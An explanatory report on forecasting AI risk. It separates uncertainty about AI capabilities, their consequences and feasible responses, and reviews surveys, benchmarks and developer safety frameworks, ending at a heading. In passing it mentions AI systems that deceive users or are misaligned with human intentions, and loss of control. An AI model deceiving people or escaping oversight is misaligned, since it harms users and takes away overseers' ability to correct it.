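# Separating uncertainty about AI capabilities, their consequences, and feasible responses

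## What are the three uncertainties, and why keep them apart?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) try to work out what harm AI systems could do, how likely it is, and what might prevent it. The harms they discuss range from fraud and lost jobs to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because a question like "how dangerous will AI be by 2040?" combines three others: what the systems will be able to do, how that will affect people and institutions, and which countermeasures would work and whether anyone will adopt them.

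A *capability* is something AI systems can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses them for it. A *consequence* is what happens to people and institutions given some level of capability. A *response* is a deliberate action, by developers, governments or others, meant to change the consequences. School essays give an example of each. A chatbot's ability to write a passable essay on *Macbeth* is a capability. How many pupils hand in such essays, and what they then fail to learn, are consequences. Moving essay writing into supervised lessons is a response. A teacher who has watched the chatbot write an essay can be certain about the capability and still have very little idea about the consequences or the response.

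Climate science has long used a similar division. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, divides its work among three groups, according to its *Working Groups* page. The first assesses the physical science of the climate, the second assesses how vulnerable societies and ecosystems are and the consequences for them, and the third assesses options for limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The match is imperfect because the second group also assesses ways to adapt. An adaptation such as a sea wall is a response under the definitions above, because it is a deliberate action meant to change the consequences.

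Writers on AI make much the same split. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, organises its evidence around what general-purpose AI can do, what emerging risks it poses, and what risk management exists and how well it works. It puts societal resilience, AI's equivalent of the sea wall, under risk management. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same three questions for the economy.

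When people don't keep the three uncertainties apart, they can seem to disagree when they are only answering different questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examine predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They trace much of the apparent disagreement to forecasters predicting different things: technical capability, deployment, or the transformation of society. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Wording accounts for some of that gap, since Sarma and colleagues report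 that framing alone can move such dates by ten to fifteen years. But someone who quotes 2047 and someone who quotes 2116 may not disagree about the technology. Clearing up definitions doesn't end the argument, though, as the same researchers find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Where the lines fall

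*Adoption*, the spread of a capability into actual use, counts as a consequence. A system that passes every test may go unused for years because of cost, regulation or habit, and the test results won't show how long. Performance on tests before release also does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Defining capability to include adoption would hide that gap.

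This report also counts what AI systems tend to do by default as a consequence, though this choice is less obvious. A test can show that a system is able to deceive a user without showing whether it is inclined to. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define misalignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers draws a similar distinction. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to examine a model's propensities, such as its tendency to make things up, as a source of risk beyond its capabilities. Neither source classifies propensities as consequences. This report does so by convention, to limit the capability component to questions that a test of ability can settle.

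Uncertainty about responses concerns whether training, oversight or law can change what systems do. If a model fabricates legal citations, the fabrication and the harm to clients are consequences. Whether a new training method would stop the fabrication is a question about responses. The two are hard to separate completely because a model's default behaviour already results from someone's training choices. "Default" therefore has to mean what ordinary practice produces when nobody takes extra measures, and even then some cases don't fit neatly.

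Uncertainty about responses has two parts. *Efficacy* is how much a response would change the outcome if it were in place. *Feasibility* is how likely people are to adopt it and keep it up. A response can rate high on one and low on the other. A worldwide ban on large data centres might prevent a good deal of harm but has little prospect of passing, while a voluntary pledge is easy to obtain but may accomplish nothing. An expert who calls a proposal "unrealistic" could mean that it would fail, which calls for better engineering, or that nobody will try it, which calls for political work.

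### The arithmetic

These definitions fit into one formula. Let *c* stand for a level of capability and *r* for a response, with "no response" as one of the options. Then

P(harm) = Σ P(c) × P(r given c) × P(harm given c and r)

where the sum runs over every combination of capability level and response. This is the ordinary law of total probability. It holds for anyone whose beliefs are consistent, so long as the levels and the responses do not overlap and between them cover every case. It does not require the components to be independent of one another.

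P(c) is the capability component. P(r given c) is feasibility, which depends on *c* because governments may act only after a system has alarmed them. The last factor covers both consequences and efficacy. When *r* is "no response", it gives the consequence component alone. Efficacy is how much the factor falls when *r* is a real response instead.

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, are assessing a harm that can occur only if AI reaches a certain capability. Ana thinks the capability is nearly sure to arrive (0.9) but unlikely to cause the harm if nobody responds (0.1). Ben doubts that it will arrive (0.3) but sees a higher chance of harm if it does and nobody responds (0.3). Both expect half the harm to remain after whatever response people make (0.5).

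- Ana: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045
- Ben: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045

Ana and Ben disagree about the consequences of the capability, but comparing their overall estimates wouldn't reveal this, because both are 4.5%. When the capability arrives, Ana replaces her 0.9 probability of its arrival with 1 and her estimate rises to 5%, while Ben replaces his 0.3 with 1 and his rises to 15%.

A wide gap between two forecasters' totals can also come from a single disagreement that events can settle. Suppose a third forecaster, Cleo, shares Ana's view of the consequences and the response but gives the capability only a 0.3 chance of arriving. Her total is 1.5%, a third of Ana's. If the capability arrives, their totals will match without either having to persuade the other.

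Ana and Ben could share the figure of 0.5 and still disagree about the response. If people adopt a response with probability *f*, and it removes a fraction *e* of the harm, then the share of harm that remains is 1 − *f* × *e*. This is one half if the response is certain to be adopted and removes half the harm (*f* = 1, *e* = 0.5), or if it has an even chance of being adopted and would remove all the harm (*f* = 0.5, *e* = 1). If Ana holds the first view and Ben the second, Ana should want a more effective response, while Ben should want more votes for the existing one.

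Informal debate has moved partly toward separating these uncertainties. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, and in the online discussion *Stop talking about p(doom)* one participant proposed splitting it into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. That would distinguish Ana's view from Ben's, but the second number would still combine uncertainty about consequences with uncertainty about responses.

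### Forecasts with and without an "if"

Ana's 4.5% is an *unconditional* forecast, her overall estimate across all scenarios. Her 5% is a *conditional* forecast, which assumes that a stated event has occurred. The unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional ones, each weighted by how likely its scenario is. For Ana, that is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0% = 4.5%. Many sets of conditional forecasts produce the same average, so anyone who wants the conditional forecasts has to ask for them rather than work them out from the average.

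*Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), an announcement from Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, shows how to ask whether one outcome depends on another. In its example, users forecast whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. They put the chance at 56% if the search engine Bing gained at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. As Metaculus points out, two people could give identical forecasts for Bing's share and for Alphabet's value but have very different ideas of how the two are connected.

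Once the outcome is known, Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true and discards the other. This is a serious limitation for AI risk, because if the capability in the example never arrives, nobody will learn whether Ana's 5% was better than Ben's 15%. Even if it does arrive, whether the harm follows is a single outcome, which can't do much to distinguish 5% from 15%. Forecasters earn a reputation for accuracy over many questions.

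The best-known forecasters with such a reputation are *superforecasters*, generalists with a documented record of highly accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Karger and colleagues use the term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Their edge persisted over several years, so luck is a poor explanation. But they earned it on geopolitical questions, and we can't tell from their record how far it carries over to technology without precedent.

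Conditional forecasts are also closer to what a decision-maker needs. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies.

*Forecasting the way I think about it* explains that a forecast conditional on a policy differs from an estimate of the policy's effect, because a government's decision to adopt the policy is also evidence about the circumstances. In an invented example, a new capability is equally likely to turn out alarming or mild. Without a safety law, harm follows in 40% of the alarming cases and 4% of the mild ones, and the law halves both figures. Legislators pass the law in 80% of the alarming cases and 20% of the mild ones. A consistent forecaster would then put the chance of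 harm at 16.4% if the law passes and 11.2% if it does not, which makes the law look dangerous even though it halves the risk in both cases.

So to estimate efficacy, we have to ask instead what would happen if someone put the response in place and everything else stayed the same. The essay objects that answers to this question are hardly forecasts, because a world in which only the policy changes never occurs, so nobody can score them. This seems right, and it means that estimates of efficacy need support from experiments or past cases, because a forecaster's track record can't show that they are reliable.

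### Being unsure and disagreeing

A person's uncertainty is how widely they spread probability over the possible outcomes. *Disagreement* is how far apart different people's forecasts are. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance are as uncertain as possible about whether it will happen, but they agree completely. If one instead gives it 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50%, but each is nearly certain and they disagree almost as much as possible.

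A *variance decomposition* divides the variance of a group's pooled forecast exactly into individual uncertainty, which is the average uncertainty of its members, and disagreement, which is the spread between their forecasts. A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*), so both pairs above, with a pooled forecast of 50%, have a pooled variance of 0.25. For the pair who agree, all 0.25 is individual uncertainty. For the pair at 1% and 99%, individual uncertainty contributes 0.0099 and disagreement the other 0.2401. One component can also dominate in real surveys. In *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, individual uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the total when inflation is at its target.

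Because most surveys collect only one number from each person, economists have often used disagreement between respondents as a stand-in for uncertainty. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested this on a European Central Bank survey that asks for full probability distributions. For inflation one year ahead, the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty was essentially zero between 1999 and 2013. Average uncertainty climbed from 2007 and stayed nearly 50% above its level before the financial crisis, while disagreement spiked during the crisis and then fell back. For other variables and time spans, the correlations were mostly positive but weak.

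The warning applies to AI too. Experts who give similar estimates may all be guessing, while experts who disagree may each be quite sure of their own answer. To find out what experts disagree about, researchers look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. Whether the capability arrives is a crux for Ben but barely one for Ana.

### What one catastrophe estimate leaves out

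You also can't tell from a probability how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for CSET, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six faces, which justifies a confidence of 1/6. And since the three unseen faces might all have stars, as many as 4/6 of the faces could have one. Part of your uncertainty comes from randomness, because you can't predict the roll. The rest comes from ignorance about the die, and Lohn thinks ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe.

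Lohn borrows two terms from the mathematics of evidence. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. The difference between them is ignorance. An expert's position then consists of three numbers that add up to one: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it, leaving ignorance out.

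| Position | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with full information | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Possible worrier | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

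Both experts in the table would put the probability of catastrophe at 25% if asked. One has complete evidence, most of which points to safety, while the other has almost no evidence either way. A government might reasonably pay for research in the second situation and see no use for it in the first.

The sceptic and the worrier are based on a real disagreement, in which one group of forecasters put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.001 and another put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that people whose estimates differ by a factor of 250 could in principle have the same evidence *for* catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. From the reasons the groups gave, he infers that this isn't what happened, and that the worried forecasters saw more evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics saw more against it. But nobody had asked the forecasters questions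 that would settle it.

The method is weakest at the step from evidence to probability. Someone with 99.6% ignorance reaches a probability of 25% only by setting the ignorance aside and using the small amount of evidence on each side. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, another common convention, would give 49.9%. Combining experts' views is just as sensitive to assumptions. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 0.32 if the remainder in each case is ignorance, but if it is evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief drops to 0.042 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. He concedes that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief.

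His practical advice still holds despite these difficulties, because it doesn't require a combination rule. Policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They can ask both questions about each factor in the formula. Ana might have years of test results to support her 0.9 and little more than a hunch to support her 0.1, and anyone deciding what research to fund next would want to know about that difference.

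## Which of the three does each forecast, survey and risk assessment address?

Ana might rely on test results from organisations that measure AI systems directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and finds out how long human experts need for the same tasks. It then estimates each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds at a set rate, such as 50% or 80%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model to turn trends in such measurements into forecast dates for milestones, such as AI that can take over all the coding at an AI company.

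Other organisations ask people for their forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the largest in a series of surveys of AI researchers. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions to a standing panel nearly every month, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) details the methods. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity with 169 participants, and it checked their early forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It has also run a study of biological risk that covers all three components. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and others about growth and jobs. A yearly public survey, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion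 and *uplift*, which is how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task.

Forecasting sites also host questions about policy. One question in the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2026 contest on Metaculus is whether the United States will enact an AI safety statute or executive order that year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include one on new US export controls for AI chips, and the initiative also asks whether the US or UK will give tax incentives to companies that pass an independent AI security audit.

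Two large reviews, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, gather existing evidence. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out when they will add safeguards, and risk reports, which assess the models they have built.

| Instrument | Who runs it | What it asks or measures | Component | Conditional? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
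| Time horizons | METR | Length of software tasks AI can complete | Capability | No (measurement) | Other kinds of work, use outside tests |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Combined benchmark scores | Capability | No (measurement) | Use outside tests |
| Timelines model | AI Futures Project | Dates for milestones in automating AI research | Capability | Only on the model's assumptions | Most effects on society |
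| Yearly public survey | AI Futures Project and AI Digest | Benchmarks, uplift, revenues, public opinion | Capability, adoption, some other consequences | No | Long-run effects |
| Surveys of AI researchers | AI Impacts | Dates for tasks and full automation, long-run outcomes | Capability, consequences | Partly | Efficacy and feasibility |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | Forecasting Research Institute | New questions each month | Mostly capability and consequences | Not at first, often in 2026 | Efficacy |
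| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Forecasting Research Institute | Long-term risks from AI and other sources | Mostly consequences | Mostly no | Which component drives the total |
| Economic survey | Karger and colleagues | Growth, jobs, policy | All three | Yes | Harms outside the economy |
| Biological-risk study | Forecasting Research Institute | Epidemic risk with AI, with and without safeguards | All three | Yes | Other risks |
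| Policy questions | Metaculus, RAND Forecasting Initiative | Whether governments will act by a given date | Response (feasibility) | Mostly no | Efficacy |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Bengio and colleagues | Review of existing evidence | All three | No forecasts of its own | Probabilities |
| *AI Index* | Stanford HAI | Yearly data on AI and its uses | All three | No (measurement) | Probabilities |
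| Safety frameworks and risk reports | AI developers | Whether a model crosses a danger threshold, and what to do then | Capability, response | Yes, as "if–then" rules | Adoption, most effects on society |

### Capability on its own

METR's figure measures capability about as purely as anything in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions that in May 2026 METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This means METR would expect the model to succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The figure can rise even if nobody buys or uses the model, so it doesn't show whether a company would trust the model with a three-hour job. It also covers only software work. The Epoch index draws on more kinds of test, but it doesn't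 convert points into lost jobs or successful cyberattacks.

People choose which capabilities to track based on what they believe about consequences. The AI Futures Project's milestones concern AI research because the group expects automated research to speed up everything else. The yearly public survey reflects the same idea. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 2025 edition as tracking something like the "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research produces a surge in capabilities and, with it, a range of risks to humanity. Someone who expects most of the harm to come from fraudsters using cheap chatbots would want different measurements, and might care more about how convincing a cloned voice is than about whether a model can improve its own training code.

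A benchmark can also be narrower than the ability it is named for. One survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel included a question on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone wouldn't mean much. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, the AI systems now answer different questions, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this reading, but the objections come from the panel's own respondents.

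### How the expert panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has the most elaborate design of the surveys. It questions experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. Murphy and colleagues looked for experts whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited authors and contributors to leading models. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys included 119 researchers at policy organisations, 76 computer scientists who work on AI, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had proved diligent in earlier research.

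The experts who agreed to take part differed from the full group the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues find that weighting the answers to correct these imbalances barely changes the main results, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how much someone enjoys forecasting. Experts also dropped out, with completed expert surveys falling by 23% between the first survey and the next, leaving 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and then by another 4%.

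The Forecasting Research Institute sends its panellists a survey, called a *wave*, roughly once a month. Each wave has five or six questions, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. It will repeat some questions yearly to track whether the same people change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panellists estimated AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Separate one-off surveys couldn't show that people had changed their minds, because a difference between their results might only mean that different people replied.

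For a yes-or-no event, panellists give a probability. For a quantity, such as a test score, they usually give a middle estimate, a lower one that they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The institute can then measure each person's uncertainty as well as the disagreement between people. Across the questions in this format, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

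When the date in a question arrives, the institute *resolves* the question by establishing what happened, using published data where it can. For the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, it will use the figure that Epoch AI reports, or consult at least three outside experts if there is no credible figure. Where no suitable data exist, the panellists estimate the true value on the resolution date. The institute may also score some future questions by comparing panellists' answers with one another, but it did not use this method in the first three waves. The question about AI's impact on society will never resolve because the answer is a matter of judgement, so the institute awards prizes for the best explanations instead.

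Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasters can win more. The scoring is meant to reward experts for reporting what they actually believe. For probabilities, the institute uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If an expert believes that an event is 70% likely and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may still gain by gambling on an extreme forecast if most of the money goes to a few top performers.

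### What the panel's questions cover

Murphy and colleagues sort LEAP's questions into capabilities, adoption, impacts, inputs to AI development, and scenarios that combine several outcomes, with no category for responses. They also publish every question from Waves 1 to 3, so these can be counted by component. For later waves, the Forecasting Research Institute's public summaries describe the main subjects but not necessarily every question. These summaries are *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* for Wave 4, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* for Wave 8, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) for Wave 9, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* for Wave 10.

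Each question is counted once, under whatever its answer would measure, even if it is open-ended or has several dates or parts. Questions about investment, electricity use and data-centre capacity go in a separate column for inputs because they belong to none of the three components. For Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10, the numbers are counts of subjects in the summaries, not of questions.

| Waves | Capability | Adoption | Other consequences | Response | Inputs | Total |
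|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the first three waves, the capability questions cover FrontierMath, the general pace of progress, famous unsolved mathematics problems, open and closed models' benchmark scores, and AI's cognitive limitations (two questions). The adoption questions cover driverless taxi rides, sales of drugs discovered with AI, barriers to adoption (two questions), and AI in scientific papers, at work, in classrooms and as a companion. The questions about other consequences cover employment and AI's overall impact on society.

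Some of these choices are debatable; drug sales, for instance, could count as a consequence beyond adoption. Two of the 18 entries only collected written answers, and the institute dropped the classroom question from its analysis because people understood it in opposite ways. Without those three, the counts are 5, 6, 2, 0 and 2. No reasonable reclassification would put many entries in the response column. The closest thing to a response in the first three waves is "restrictive regulations", but it is listed as a possible barrier to adoption, not as a possible way to prevent harm.

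The only question about responses, in Wave 9, is about feasibility, specifically when the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A well-specified question should be applied this strictly, but it means a government can intervene quite forcefully without its action counting. Neither outcome would show whether restricting a release makes anyone safer.

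One is a minimum for the panel as a whole, because the count leaves out Waves 5 to 7, which covered robotics, economic effects, and security and geopolitics. The last of these could easily have involved policy. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's organizers explain the gap by saying that they tend to study risk in separate projects, where they can recruit people who know the particular risk well. A deeper reason is probably that nobody can score an estimate of how well a response would work, so a panel that pays for accuracy will tend to ask whether governments will act.

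In 2026, many of the questions became conditional. In Waves 9 and 10, panellists forecast the same outcome under different assumptions about the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. For deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 1.65 million in the slow scenario and 500,000 in the rapid one. Two people who disagree about how fast AI is moving can now compare what they think a given pace would lead to.

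The separation is only partial, though. The scenarios fix capabilities only up to 2030, while some of the outcomes lie in 2050 or 2100. A forecaster who assumes slow progress until 2030 may still expect a breakthrough in 2035, so the long-range answers include considerable uncertainty about capabilities, especially in the slow scenario. They also reflect beliefs about responses. Some panellists gave low odds of an AI catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Someone who considered the technology just as dangerous but expected no such rules might give much higher odds.

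### When a capability question depends on something else

The AI Impacts surveys show how hard it is to keep adoption out of people's answers. In 2016, 2022 and October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, keeping most of the questions identical so that it could compare the results. The 2023 edition had 2,778 participants, up from 738 the year before, partly because AI Impacts recruited from six venues instead of two. Some of the change in results between editions may therefore come from who was asked. Not everyone received every question. For example, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that each participant answered one of three versions of a question on whether AI that does nearly all research and development would cause an explosive acceleration of progress.

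In one survey, AI researchers estimated when AI could do particular tasks, such as building a payment-processing website, and when it could beat people at everything. They also judged how good or bad the long-run results would be. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) cites their median estimate of about a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. For this question, researchers had to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, so the 5% is a conditional forecast, though people often quote it as an overall one. On responses, researchers were asked whether society should give safety research a higher priority, but not how much harm the extra research would prevent.

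These figures are from 2023, a long time ago in this field. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. The AI Impacts blog still listed no results from it in January 2026.

The question about jobs produced the 2116 date for the full automation of labour, against 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of that gap to deployment, but the 774 participants who answered the question were estimating when every occupation would become *automatable*, and were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. If the questions are read literally, the two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that are better at every task should be able to fill every job.

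The two forecasts reach a 10% chance in 2027 and 2037, but they are 69 years apart at 50%. AI Impacts notes that this pair of questions "got very different answers" in earlier editions too, so the gap isn't a fluke of one sample. The word "occupation" probably makes respondents picture actual workplaces, with customers, managers and unions, and add decades for resistance that the question told them to ignore. Or they may find it easier to imagine a machine completing a list of tasks than a whole career. The published answers aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. Either way, it would be a mistake to read 2116 as a forecast of capability alone or of deployment.

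In LEAP's Wave 8, by contrast, the definition of artificial general intelligence itself includes conditions beyond capability. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and it must be commercially available. Panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert's answer was 2050, assuming that it happens this century.

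That last requirement makes the question partly about what companies and governments will allow, as well as what AI can do. If a developer built such a system in 2032 but kept it for internal use, or a government blocked its release, the capability would exist and might have considerable consequences, but the question would stay open. Either is plausible, since Anthropic had already held its Mythos model back from general release, and one wave later the same panel gave even odds of a government restricting a release by 2030. A panellist could answer 2050 because she thinks the technology is hard or because she expects strict regulation. METR's time horizons don't have this problem, because METR could still measure a model that is not on general sale.

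LEAP's question on the general pace of progress is explicitly about capabilities only, whether or not regulation or social norms might stop people from using them. But panellists forecast what share of the panel will choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, rather than the probability that progress will be rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many panellists probably misread this question.

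One panellist might see a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Another might be certain that the result will be borderline and split the panel 30 to 70. Both should answer 30%, but only the first thinks there is a real chance of AI overtaking the best human minds by 2030. The institute corrected the wording of its report and maintains that its main findings stand. The critic suggests asking directly for the probability and using separate questions for scoring. That seems better, even though it gives up a question that can be scored.

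### Responses in reviews and company documents

Responses get more space outside the forecasting surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, has three chapters, which cover capabilities, risks and responses in that order. The capabilities chapter covers current systems and the outlook to 2030. The risks chapter covers malicious use (such as cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control), and effects on society as a whole (such as on jobs and human autonomy). The last chapter, on risk management, includes the practices of AI companies, technical safeguards, and the special problems of models that anyone can download.

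Some of the evidence in the report's chapter on risks is about capabilities rather than consequences, though. Much of the evidence on biological weapons, for instance, comes from tests of what models know and how well they help people with laboratory work. How many attacks would follow is a separate question that has been studied much less. The report doesn't add probabilities of its own, so it gives readers the evidence on each component but no estimate that combines them.

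The *AI Index* presents data rather than arguments. Stanford HAI's introduction to the 2026 edition describes a gap between what AI can do and how prepared people are to manage it, so it compares capability with response. An expert survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026), a US think tank, addresses responses. Most of the 350 experts think that governance is failing, and one of their top concerns is that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. This concern involves both halves of the response component, because a government under the companies' power might never pass a rule, or might pass one and not enforce it.

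Developers' safety frameworks have to connect capabilities to responses because they are promises about what the company will do. They consist mostly of if–then rules. The company picks a few severe harms, describes a level of capability that would make each one notably more likely, tests its models for that level, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches it. One threshold in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a model that meaningfully helps people with only basic training to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with new weapons.

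A capability threshold is practical because a company can test for it before release, while harm shows up only afterwards. But someone has to judge the consequences before any testing, by deciding which ability is dangerous and how much of it is too much. In the formula given earlier, the company uses the tests to determine *c* and chooses the safeguards, *r*. The probability of harm given both is largely an assumption. If the assumption is wrong, a model can pass every test and still do damage in a way that no threshold covers, or it can trigger expensive safeguards against something that would never have happened. Harms that build up through widespread use, such as job losses or dependence on chatbots, mostly have no threshold, since no single ability causes them.

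Risk reports are broader. In them, a company describes what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how harm could occur and which safeguards are in place, then judges the overall level of risk. They are among the few documents in which a developer has to take a position on all of these components at once, though only for its own models. However, the overall rating can hide which component it depends on. When METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, its best guess was to agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or training. A low rating based on limited capabilities will stop being valid as the models improve.

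## How well have forecasters predicted what AI can do?

If a risk is rated low because AI's capabilities are limited, the rating is useful only to someone who can tell how long those limits will last. Forecasters have tried to predict this for several years, and most expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

An early case involved MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. In 2021, when the best score was 6.9%, forecasters commissioned by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted a score of about 52% by 2025. Models reached 50.3% in 2022, which *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) described as much faster than predicted. The forecasters had little data to work from. A commenter on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, which scored the forecasts, recalled that the only results available in 2021 came from two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

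### The 2022 tournament

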